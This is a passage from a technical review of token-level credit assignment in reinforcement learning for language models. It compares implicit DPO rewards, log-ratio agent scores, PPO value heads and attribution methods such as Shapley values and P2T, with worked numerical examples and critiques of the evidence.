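The experiments do rule out some other explanations for the implicit models' weaknesses. One is that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Their implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but it produced no valid routes. The gap in accuracy also remained when they removed the reference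 model from the implicit reward, and when they trained explicit models on the internal states at every token, so neither the reference model nor the use of states partway through a response explains the gap.

### How the scores move during training

*Se-DPO* (2026) attributes odd token scores, such as the peaks on line breaks, to measuring too early in training rather than to an inherent fault of implicit rewards. The DPO run mentioned earlier trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 preference pairs. Across 200 sample responses from that run, only 56% of the top tokens early in training were still top tokens late in training. In the separate run with learned credit weights, the rank correlation with the final weights rose from 0.493 to 1.0.

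A correlation with the final checkpoint has to reach 1.0 at the final checkpoint, so the measure itself produces part of the rise. Training also commonly uses a smaller step size towards the end, which would make any set of scores settle, whether or not they were correct. A better test would be to train the model twice, with the data in a different order each time, and check whether the two final rankings agree.

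*Se-DPO* also measured how much each token's score varied over the second half of training. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's *entropy* at the token's position, which is high when many different next tokens are plausible. The scores therefore varied most where the writer had the most freedom to choose a word. A large score at such a position might reflect a real preference or just the model's uncertainty, and *Se-DPO* warns that the score's size alone can't distinguish the two.

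### Log-ratios from released models

The best evidence from 2026 for implicit scores comes from agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Oh and colleagues, whose proof for random environments was discussed earlier, compare a released model trained with reinforcement learning to its base version. They call the log-ratio between the two the *progress advantage*. Computing it requires no labels and no further training.

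In their main test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and the log-ratio selected one of the attempts. The table shows percentage success rates for two agents, Gemma4-4B first and Qwen3.5-9B second. A greedy attempt always uses the most likely next token. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | Average attempt | Greedy attempt | Chosen by log-ratio | Any of eight |
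|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool calls) | 17.5 / 38.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 22.0 / 48.0 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 41.6 / 26.4 | 32.0 / 21.0 | 45.0 / 42.0 | 53.0 / 49.0 |
| AgentDojo (general tasks) | 38.8 / 89.0 | 48.5 / 94.8 | 43.3 / 91.8 | 48.5 / 94.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline (customer service) | 34.5 / 64.8 | 34.0 / 60.0 | 48.0 / 72.0 | 58.0 / 78.0 |

The log-ratio's choice beat the average attempt in all eight cases. It beat the greedy attempt in four, tied in two and lost in two. On average across the benchmarks, it also beat three trained reward models and three methods based on the model's confidence.

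The log-ratio also predicted whether an attempt would succeed. On the airline tasks, a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. Gemma's log-ratios also predicted the success of two Qwen models, at 75% and 73%, so the signal isn't only a model's confidence in its own writing. On a second set of tasks, in retail, successful attempts scored higher 66% to 72% of the time, and a commercial language model used as a judge predicted success better than the log-ratio for three of the four agents.

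These results show that log-ratios contain information about success, but they are weaker evidence that the individual token scores are right. Oh and colleagues had to combine the scores into one number per attempt, and the best way to do this varied by task. To choose among attempts, they averaged the token scores in each step and took the lowest average. To predict success, they took the highest token score in each step and averaged these across steps. Selecting the best combination for each task makes the results look better than they would on new tasks. However, they report that a single fixed combination still beat the other methods.

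It is also unclear how much the comparison with the base model adds. Oh and colleagues also tried predicting success on the airline tasks from the released model's log-probabilities alone. This method had an average rank of 2.31, almost the same as the log-ratio's 2.25 (lower is better). The paper's one token-by-token illustration favours the log-ratio. In it, an agent correctly refuses to cancel a flight. The log-ratio gives positive scores to the agent's tool calls and to most of the relevant terms, such as "business class", while the plain log-probability penalises them. But every step in this example is correct, so it can't show whether wrong tokens would get low scores.

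The base model is usually the wrong reference. In theory, the reference should be the model from which reinforcement learning started, but companies seldom release it. A ratio to the base model also includes the effects of every other training stage, such as learning a chat style or a format for tool calls. Oh and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch on a model they trained themselves to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With the true reference, the log-ratio selected a successful attempt out of 128 for each of 64 puzzles. With the base model as the reference, it beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points. In a second game, where moves sometimes failed by chance, the choice of reference made little difference, and the log-ratio missed many successful attempts with every reference.

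### Adding up tokens

If single-token scores are noisy, sums over longer stretches might be more reliable. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this, because moving credit between tokens within a stretch doesn't change the stretch's total. A conversation with four turns of 100 tokens has hundreds of places where the division of credit between neighbouring tokens is arbitrary, but only three boundaries between turns.

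Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, use sums of this kind. They train an implicit reward model on only the final results of conversations between their model and a simulated user, then add up the token scores within each of the model's turns. In a maths tutoring example, the first turn, in which the tutor resolves an ambiguity in the question, had the highest total from the 20th training step onwards. The scores of individual tokens in the same conversation kept changing, and words such as "with" and "please" sometimes received high rewards. Across a fixed set of conversations, the ranking of turns settled quickly, much faster than the ranking of tokens.

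A ranking can settle quickly and still be wrong, but Wang and colleagues also compared theirs with human judgement. Three experts agreed on the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, which gave 64 labels. The turn totals matched 47 of them. Random choice would match about 16, and Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58. This is good evidence that the totals follow content to some extent, though the sample is small. Some of the agreement could come from turn length, since a longer turn has more token scores to add up, and the paper doesn't compare its totals with a simple rule based on length.

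The turn totals were also usually more useful for training. Across three tasks and three training algorithms, Wang and colleagues compared them with PRIME, which uses the implicit reward of every token. The totals gave better task results in seven of the nine comparisons. PRIME was more accurate in the other two, both on maths tutoring.

The size of the totals was less reliable than their order. Even on a fixed set of conversations, the relationship between implicit reward and final result kept changing in scale during training. A second version of the method therefore uses the turn totals only to divide up the actual final reward $R$. Turn $k$, with total $T_k$, receives

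$$R\cdot\frac{e^{T_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{T_j/\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ is now a setting that controls how unevenly the reward is divided. This version matched 48 of the 64 human labels. However, $R$ is between 0 and 1, so every turn gets a share of zero or more. The method can mark a turn as less helpful than the others but never as harmful.

Adding up token scores is a reasonable way to judge a tutor's whole turn but a poor way to find a single wrong number, because it also matters how the signal is spread. *Se-DPO* found that the noise in neighbouring token scores is nearly independent, with a correlation below 0.05. If the noise in each token's score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the sum of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.0. When a turn is slightly unhelpful throughout and every token should score −0.02, the problem is too small to see in any one token, but the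 sum of −2.0 is twice the noise. When one wrong digit should score −0.5 and every other token zero, the digit's score is five times the noise in a single token but only half the noise in the sum. Taking an average instead of a sum doesn't change these ratios.

Summing token scores also doesn't remove errors that all the tokens share. If an answer is correct but its style is unfamiliar, many of its tokens may get scores that are too low, and these errors add up instead of cancelling. Razin and colleagues already summed scores over whole responses when they measured accuracy, and on the reworded maths test those sums were right only 51.5% of the time.

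## Can a value head tell a good next step from a bad one?

The standard losses for explicit and implicit reward models use one score for the whole response. A value head's loss uses a prediction at every token, so it has a better claim to a meaningful score at each one. PPO usually puts the head on its own copy of the language model, known as the *critic*, and trains it on responses that the policy has just written. Let $\hat V_k$ be the head's output after token $k$, and $\hat V_0$ its output for the prompt alone. If only the finished response of $n$ tokens earns a reward $R$, the usual loss is

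$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat V_k-R\big)^2.$$

All the predictions for a response have the same target, as in Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, but squared error pushes each one toward the average outcome for its prefix, as in TCRM. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TPPO* that, with unlimited data from a fixed policy, the loss is lowest when every output equals the true prefix value. Real training is far from this ideal because almost every long prefix comes with only a single 0 or 1, and the policy keeps changing.

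### How a wrong value becomes a wrong advantage

PPO converts the values into advantages. Ignoring the KL penalty, let $\delta_k=\hat V_k-\hat V_{k-1}$ be the change in predicted value at token $k$. At the last token, the actual reward replaces the prediction, so $\delta_n=R-\hat V_{n-1}$. *Generalised advantage estimation* adds up the changes from token $k$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each token:

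$$\hat A_k=\delta_k+\lambda\,\delta_{k+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{k+2}+\dots+\lambda^{n-k}\delta_n.$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is the one-step estimate. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave the full-return estimate, $R-\hat V_{k-1}$.

This example uses the last three lines of the earlier arithmetic solution, which fails because line 5 gives 17 × 6 as 112. Each line again counts as one token. The true value before line 5 is 0.62. Suppose the value head outputs 0.60 there and doesn't lower its prediction until after line 6.

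| Line | True value after | Head's value after | One-step advantage, true / head | Full-return advantage, true / head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: 17 × 6 = 112 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.65 | −0.57 / +0.05 | −0.62 / −0.60 |
| 6: 1,200 + 112 = 1,312 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00 / −0.35 | −0.05 / −0.65 |
| 7: 1,312 − 100 = 1,212 | Reward is 0 | Reward is 0 | −0.05 / −0.30 | −0.05 / −0.30 |

With the one-step estimate, PPO would make the wrong product more likely. The full-return estimate penalizes all three lines, but it penalizes line 6 the most, even though that line adds its numbers correctly.

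### VinePPO's test

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) checked how often value heads make errors like these. They fine-tuned two open models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, then trained them with PPO on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). At the end of each reasoning step, they sampled 256 continuations from the policy and treated the share that reached the correct answer as the true value of the prefix. The standard error of this share is at most about 0.03.

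The VinePPO paper compares the value head with its own method, which replaces the value head with the average result of a few continuations, nine by default. With VinePPO, the average training step for the 7B model on MATH took 583 seconds instead of 312. The results below are also for that model and dataset.

Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. The value head's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training, while VinePPO's was between 70% and 90% throughout. The value head often gave high values to prefixes that almost never led to a right answer, and low values to prefixes that nearly always did.

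Even VinePPO's accuracy doesn't mean it can detect small differences. Nine continuations can average 4/9 or 5/9, but nothing within 0.05 of 0.5. An accuracy above 70% must therefore come mostly from prefixes where success or failure is already nearly certain. Those easy cases probably raise the value head's 65% accuracy too.

The ranking test is closer to what token credit requires. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the step with the highest predicted value also had the highest true value. The value head's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. Many of these choices were probably close, since most steps in a sample from MATH barely changed the chance of success. But VinePPO identified the best step with high accuracy on the same kind of choice.

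The head's errors also grew as the solution went on, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the head relies on memorisation. Early steps resemble its training data, but later steps are more varied, and the head fails to generalise to them.

No experiment in the paper tested this explanation directly. The nearest evidence is an experiment that varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's choices are. Higher temperatures helped VinePPO learn faster but didn't help PPO, which became unstable at the highest setting. This is consistent with a value head that is less accurate on unfamiliar text, but the experiment measured the policy's accuracy rather than the head's errors. A better test would compare the head's errors on familiar and unfamiliar prefixes at the same point in a solution.

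The results would also fit a simpler kind of memorisation, in which the head learned only how often the policy solves each problem. Its predictions would then be good at the start of a solution and get worse as the solution moved towards certain success or failure. Training used 64 responses to every problem, which gave the head plenty of data to learn these rates.

### A baseline or token credit?

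The value heads in these experiments scored well on the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues take as evidence that the heads weren't undertrained.

A head can have high explained variance without being able to rank steps. Suppose half the problems have an average value of 0.9 and half have an average of 0.1, and individual steps move these values up or down by 0.1. A head that always outputs the problem's average has an explained variance of 0.94, yet it gives every step in a solution the same value.

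Such a head would still be useful in PPO as a baseline, an expected reward subtracted from the actual one so that success on a hard problem counts for more than success on an easy one. With $\lambda=1$, errors in the baseline add noise to training but don't bias it, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *Le Critique*, so a rough average is enough.

Token credit depends on small differences in value between neighbouring prefixes. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the estimate also includes $\hat V_k$, which depends on the chosen token, so errors in $\hat V_k$ can favour the wrong token. At the common setting of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.6%, and nearly all of a token's credit comes from differences between the head's predictions. Even at $\lambda=1$, the gap between the advantages of neighbouring tokens in one response is exactly the head's predicted change in value,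 so reading those advantages as token scores means relying on the head to get these changes right.

The *TPPO* experiments directly measured how value changes within a response. At five points in a PPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, Wang and colleagues took 512 responses to 64 prompts and estimated the true value at nine places in each response, using 128 continuations per place. They checked how often the head's predictions moved in the same direction as the estimates from one place to the next, leaving out intervals where the estimate didn't change. Agreement fell from 50.3% at the first checkpoint to 45.9% at the last. In one response, the policy falsely claimed that an equation had only one solution, and the head's prediction rose by 0.04 even though the estimated chance of success fell by 0.99.

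Sampling noise in the estimates would pull agreement towards 50%, so even a perfect head would score below 100%, but noise wouldn't push agreement below 50%. Each interval covers a tenth of a response, so this test can't show whether the head is right about any single token.

### Repairing the starting point and the loss

The loss has the right target, so these failures don't prove that value heads can't do the task. *Start Classifying* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes squared error as statistically valid and attributes the difficulty to optimisation. If this is right, better training should help.

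One suspect is the starting point. Developers often start the value head from a reward model, whose scores before the last token aren't trained forecasts. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, instead pretrain the head on the final rewards of responses from a fixed policy. They then use $\lambda=1$ to train the head and a value that depends on the response length $\ell$ to train the policy:

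$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha\ell}.$$

The weights in the advantage formula then sum to about $\alpha\ell$, where $\alpha$ is a hyperparameter, so credit reaches back over a similar fraction of each response, whether long or short.

VAPO scored 60.4 on problems from AIME 2024, a maths contest, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. This score measures final task performance, not the accuracy of token values, and VAPO changes several other parts of PPO at once. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025), the value model also learns before reinforcement learning but then stays frozen, so its predictions can't follow the true values as the policy changes.

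Zhou and colleagues change the loss used to train the value head. Their value head outputs probabilities for 101 evenly spaced values, and PPO uses the probability-weighted average as the prediction. During training, the target puts most of the weight on the values nearest the observed return and some on their neighbours. Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 15.9% to 18.7%.

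They also measured prefix values, using 256 continuations from four places in each response to AIME 2024 problems. The new head's Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 19% lower than the standard head's, and the improvement was largest where the true chance of success was below 0.5. Errors were still large in the worst-calibrated group of predictions, where the average gap between predicted and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.30.

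Their other measurement is harder to interpret. With the standard head, the average advantage was −0.60 in failed responses and +0.23 in successful ones. With the new head, both were about 0.46 in size, which Zhou and colleagues present as an improvement. But perfect values give equal sizes only when half the responses succeed. If three-quarters succeed, the average advantage should be three times as large in failed responses as in successful ones. The comparison with continuations is better evidence, although it tests the level of the values and not how they rank next steps.

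### Settling for a better baseline

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces token values with a single value per prompt, the chance of success predicted from the prompt alone. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage, $R-\hat V_0$. This beat ordinary PPO on average across five sets of maths problems, by 48.1% to 44.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and by 58.1% to 56.4% for a 7-billion-parameter one. With the larger policy, a value model of only 1.5 billion parameters did slightly better, at 58.6%.

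The prompt values were rough estimates. Across 200 prompts, they had a correlation of 0.64 with the success rate over 64 attempts. The policy solved most of these prompts either almost always or almost never, but the predictions clustered around 0.6 to 0.7. Even prompts it almost never solved got a prediction of about 0.5. These rough estimates could still replace a token-level head, which suggests that PPO was getting little useful token credit from that head in these experiments.

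*SPPO* also plots an ordinary value head's predictions for ten randomly chosen problems. The curves for correct and incorrect responses overlap until the last few tokens. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to judge intermediate steps. They may be right, but the plots don't include true values from continuations. If the result was undecided until late in a response, a good value head's curves would overlap too.

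Venkatraman and colleagues improve the baseline by giving the value head information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer or a solved Sudoku grid. This doesn't bias training at $\lambda=1$, because the extra information doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses. Their measurements again concern the baseline. The better-informed heads explained more of the variation in final rewards in all three environments tested, and the policies trained with them earned higher rewards.

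One of their side experiments suggests that value differences can carry some useful credit. On a set of reasoning puzzles, they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888, so a reward 8,192 tokens away keeps 40% of its weight. The policies earned noticeably higher rewards, with or without the extra information. However, they ran each setting only twice and didn't check the value differences directly.

### Building the value from changes

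TPPO, short for Tracking-Value PPO, is aimed directly at the differences. It starts from Bayes' rule. If $V_{k-1}$ is the true chance of success before token $y_k$, the odds after it are

$$\frac{V_k}{1-V_k}=\frac{V_{k-1}}{1-V_{k-1}}\times\frac{P(y_k\mid\text{prefix, success})}{P(y_k\mid\text{prefix, failure})}.$$

Suppose the chance of success is 0.50, and the next token is "112" in 10% of the continuations that succeed and 40% of those that fail. Writing "112" multiplies the odds of success by 0.25, from 1 to 0.25, so the chance drops to 0.20.

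Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. TPPO's head outputs one number per token, sums the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability. It still learns only from the final result, through a cross-entropy loss at every prefix. Each token's number affects all later predictions, so the errors in those predictions all help train it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't guarantee that the learned numbers match the true ratios. Any sequence of values between 0 and 1, including a wrong one, can be written in this form.

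On Qwen3-8B-Base, TPPO averaged 45.9% accuracy across seven sets of maths problems, compared with 37.5% for PPO, 37.6% for VAPO and 38.0% for SPPO. The settings listed for VAPO in this comparison don't mention value pretraining. TPPO's value predictions were also closer to the estimates from continuations at every position tested in responses to AIME problems, although their error still grew towards the end.

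Wang and colleagues also compared the sign of each full-return advantage with the sign obtained from continuations. At the last four checkpoints, TPPO's agreement was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than PPO's, but this probably isn't strong evidence of better token credit. If a predicted value is between 0 and 1, the sign of $R-\hat V$ depends only on whether the response succeeded, and it matches the sign from continuations in most cases. The main exception is a prefix where all 128 continuations have the same result as the response. The reference advantage is then exactly zero, so neither a positive nor a negative advantage matches it.

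The PPO policy seems to have produced more of these prefixes. At the same four checkpoints, the share of intervals in which the estimated value changed at all was 14 to 20 points lower for PPO, a difference nearly as large as the gap in sign agreement. The gap therefore seems to come more from the responses each policy generated than from how well each value head scored them.

A controlled comparison avoids this problem by keeping the policy fixed and training different value heads for it. The standard head, trained with the same cross-entropy loss, predicted the direction of change correctly 50.7% of the time. TPPO's head was correct 52.7% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 53.8%. When Wang and colleagues kept only changes larger than one standard error, the standard head was correct 51.1% of the time and TPPO's head 53.9%.

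## Does tracing a reward back to tokens judge the text or only explain the model?

A value head predicts the reward before the response is finished, while attribution divides the reward among the tokens afterwards. Attribution needs no new training, so several groups have used it to give every token its own reward. But even an attribution that describes the reward model perfectly can be a poor measure of the text's quality, because the reward model may depend on the wrong features of the text.

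### How the methods divide a reward

The method that needs the least extra computation uses attention weights, which the reward model already computes. A transformer layer builds the state at one position from an average of information at other positions, using attention weights that are positive and add up to 1. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes the last layer's weights at the point where the model predicts the reward and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. If token $k$ has weight $\alpha_k$ and the response has reward $R$, the token gets $\alpha_k R$. This method, called attention-based credit (ABC), can also mix these rewards with the ordinary reward at the last token.

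Because the weights can't be negative, every token's score has the same sign as the whole response's reward. A false sentence in an answer with a positive reward therefore gets a positive reward too, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

RED scores tokens using the differences between successive reward-head outputs described earlier. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a question about whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response, which begins with "Yes", has a reward of 0.8, and "Yes" gets the highest token reward. RED's scores can be negative, but each depends only on the text up to its token, so "Yes" would keep its score even if the response went on to contradict itself.

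Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use Shapley values. The "players" are tokens, phrases or sentences. Add them to an empty response in some order, and record how much the reward changes when each one joins. A player's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of all $N$ players, and $v(S)$ is the reward when only the players in $S$ are present. SCAR replaces the missing players with blank spaces. The exact calculation needs a reward for every subset, or over a million rewards for 20 players. Cao and colleagues therefore group longer text into phrases or sentences and use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of $N$.

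Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, ask how much the reward would change if a meaningless "null" token replaced a given token. Their method, P2T, estimates this for all tokens at once. If $e_k$ is the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) and $e_\varnothing$ is the null token's, the estimate is

$$I_k\approx\nabla_{e_k}R\cdot(e_k-e_\varnothing).$$

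The gradient is the slope of the reward at the real token, so the estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same all the way to the null token. If the reward has levelled off near the real token, the estimate is close to zero even when replacing it with the null token would change the reward a lot.

P2T also starts from a process reward model, which already scores each reasoning step, and works out token rewards within each step. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about dividing an outcome-trained model's single reward across tokens.

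### A three-token example

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the response is "Certainly, it's 112". The right answer is 102. Treat the response as three tokens and ignore the comma. This reward model has learned that people tend to prefer polite answers and answers that contain a number, but it can't multiply. These are its (invented) rewards for every subset, with blanks for the missing tokens:

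| Tokens present | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Certainly | 0.6 |
| it's | 0 |
| 112 | 0.3 |
| Certainly, it's | 0.6 |
| Certainly, 112 | 1.2 |
| it's, 112 | 0.6 |
| All three | 1.8 |

There are six possible orders. "Certainly" joins first in two of them and adds 0.6 each time. It adds 0.6 if only "it's" is already there, and 0.9 if only "112" is. In the other two orders it joins last and raises the reward from 0.6 to 1.8, which adds 1.2. Its Shapley value is the average:

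$$\frac{0.6+0.6+0.6+0.9+1.2+1.2}{6}=0.85.$$

The next table compares the Shapley values with three other ways to score the tokens. For the prefix differences, assume the reward head's outputs partway through the text match the subset rewards above. For attention, assume weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

| Token | Shapley value | Drop when masked alone | Prefix difference | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
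| Certainly | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| it's | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 112 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.26 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The methods rank different tokens as most important, but they all give the wrong number a positive score. That positive score is correct because the number raises this model's reward.

The signs of some scores also depend on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting 3 from all the model's outputs doesn't change any Bradley-Terry preference. But SCAR defines the reward of an empty response as 0 whatever the model would output, so the shift lowers each token's Shapley value by 1, which makes all three negative but keeps their ranking. Attention-based scores reverse their ranking, because the total reward is now −1.2 and the token with the largest weight gets the largest penalty. Subtracting the model's own score for an empty response would stop the Shapley values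 from depending on the constant.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, add a step that creates a similar problem. They score each token using either Shapley values or LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the rewards of partly masked copies of the text. They then convert the scores into positive shares that add up to 1 and multiply each share by the final reward. After the shift, "Certainly" still has the largest share, but the final reward is negative, so the token that raised the reward most gets the largest penalty.

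### Testing whether an attribution describes the reward model

One test of an attribution is whether the token scores add up to the reward being divided. ABC's token rewards and exact Shapley values pass by construction, and so do RED's scores, apart from a constant for the prompt. P2T's token rewards don't add up to the step's reward. Passing this test means little, because an equal split among all tokens passes too.

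Token scores may be informative even when they don't add up to the total they are supposed to explain. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, as a way to explain a language model's choice of each next token. Even with 200 steps along the path, the scores missed the total by a median of 47%. Yet when Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the predictions.

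Deleting tokens is a more direct test. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, use two versions. Removing the highest-scoring tokens should change a classifier's prediction, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. For a reward model, removing the tokens with the highest positive scores should lower the reward more than removing random tokens does. However, the reward may also change simply because text with gaps looks unlike normal text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations insert a filler for this reason.

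Nobody seems to have published a deletion test of token attributions on a reward model. The evidence for the scores from ABC, RED, SCAR and P2T is mainly the performance of policies trained with them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) comes close to a deletion test. It adds or removes a behaviour in a response and scores the edited version with the same reward model, but this tests descriptions of behaviour rather than token scores.

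Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, ran a related test on two open reward models. A reward head's output is a sum of contributions from the network's layers, so Nadaf could divide it exactly among 64 components. Nadaf then replaced each component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measured how much the reward changed. The size of a component's contribution didn't predict the size of this change. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. In one example, a component in the last layer had the largest contribution, at 5.6, but replacing a component in the first layer had the largest effect, at 30.3.

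These correlations come from one pair of responses in each of three categories, and they concern parts of the network rather than tokens. Some disagreement is also expected, because changing the first layer changes the input to every later one. Nadaf adds that other parts of the network can compensate when a late component changes. Still, an exact division of the reward among parts of the network poorly predicted the effect of changing them, and the same could be true of tokens.

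Evidence from language models suggests that ordinary tokens are the hardest to score. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared Integrated Gradients scores with the effects of editing tokens in a small set of responses. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most scores were small and noise affected them more. A method that rewards every token has to rely on these small scores.

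A different test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it for image classifiers, on the reasoning that an explanation of what a model has learned should change when the learned weights are gone. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task and data, and that some methods look better on tasks designed so that the relevant part of the image is known. A method that passes or fails on one dataset may therefore get a different result on another.

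There seems to be no published test of this kind for token attributions on reward models either. For ABC, we can work out part of the result without running the test. The reward head comes after the last attention layer, so randomising the head leaves every attention share unchanged. Reversing the sign of the head's weights would reverse all the model's preferences and change the reward that the shares divide, but not the shares themselves.

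### Changing the null token in P2T

A good attribution should also stay about the same when the baseline, which is whatever replaces a missing token, is changed to another reasonable choice. For reward models, the best evidence on this is P2T's ablations, which change one design choice at a time. They measure the accuracy of the trained policy, so they test the scores only indirectly.

P2T gives each token its step's reward $R_s$ plus a share of an extra amount:

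$$R_k=R_s+\eta\,w_kR_s,\qquad w_k=\frac{|I_k|}{\sum_j|I_j|}.$$

The sum covers the tokens in the step, and $\eta$ is normally 0.5. Wu and colleagues add these token rewards to an ordinary training signal based on the final answer. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems:

| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
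| Final answer and step rewards | 50.6 |
| P2T, padding token as null | 53.8 |
| P2T, average embedding as null | 52.5 |
| P2T, all-zero embedding as null | 51.4 |
| P2T, end-of-turn marker as null | 50.3 |
| P2T with signed scores, padding token as null | 52.6 |

With the end-of-turn marker, P2T did slightly worse than step rewards with no token attribution. Wu and colleagues suggest that this marker carries information about whether a response is complete, so inserting it adds a signal to the text instead of removing one. The average and all-zero embeddings are artificial inputs that the reward model never saw in training. These explanations are plausible, but they mean that a token's score depends on a choice unrelated to the quality of the text. The ablations don't include margins of error, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

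Training with signed scores produced a policy that was 1.2 points less accurate than training with the standard version. This is odd, because the sign of $I_k$ is supposed to show whether a token raises or lowers the step's reward. If a correct step has a reward of 1 and a token with a weight of 0.4 lowers that reward, the signed version gives the token 0.8, while the standard version ignores the sign and gives it 1.2. If the signs distinguished good tokens from bad ones, the signed version should have trained the better policy.

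Wu and colleagues think the cause may be an imbalance between positive and negative scores within a step. Another possibility is that the size of $I_k$ shows which tokens the reward model is sensitive to, such as the numbers in a calculation, while its sign reveals little about whether those tokens are right.

The improvement is also surprisingly large for so small a change to the rewards. The extra amount for a whole step is half of one token's reward, so in a 40-token step it raises the average token's reward by 1.25%. This added 3.2 points of accuracy, and varying $\eta$ from 0.25 to 1 changed the result by at most 0.6 points. Most of the extra may go to a few important tokens, whose rewards would then rise by more than the average. Wu and colleagues don't report a control that shuffles the weights among the tokens of each step, which would show whether it matters which tokens get the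 extra.

P2T also divides a step's reward only among that step's tokens. If an error in step 2 causes step 5's low score, step 5's tokens still receive the whole penalty. Nguyen argues that an attribution has no fixed meaning until someone states which tokens are eligible and which output the scores explain. In Nguyen's next-token experiment, excluding the model's own earlier words from the attribution changed almost half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens.

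### A faithful account of a biased model

Suppose an attribution method passes all of these tests and, in the three-token example, gives "Certainly" 0.85 and "112" 0.70. These scores would be useful to a developer auditing the reward model, because they show that it rewards politeness and ignores arithmetic. But they would be seriously wrong as a teacher's marks for the response.

Real reward models have biases of this kind. In tests by Christian and colleagues, one model gave a very low score to "homosexuals". If the same bias affects longer responses, a faithful attribution will give the word a low score wherever the bias lowers the reward. An auditor could use that score to find the problem, but using it as a training reward would teach a policy to avoid the word. A more faithful attribution method wouldn't help, because it would transmit the bias more precisely.

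Attribution is better suited to auditing the reward model than to judging the text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) uses it this way, applying Shapley values to features of the response and LIME to its tokens, and also checks the reward model for bias.

The example in *SCAR* shows how easy it is to confuse explaining the model with judging the text. The reward model is a sentiment classifier, and the policy writes that some scenes in a film were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "powerful and moving story". Words in the first phrase get negative scores, while "moving" gets +4.0. These Shapley values look far more sensible than the scores from ABC, which puts much of the reward on the final full stop, but they look sensible because the task is to write positive reviews. The first phrase isn't a flaw, since the contrast would make no sense without it.

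Experiments on classifiers also show that the scores most faithful to a model are not always the ones that agree best with people. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein measured faithfulness and agreement on two small language models trained for fact checking and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scores for single tokens were more faithful when tested by removing the text they ranked as most important, while scores for interactions between tokens or phrases agreed better with the words that people had marked.

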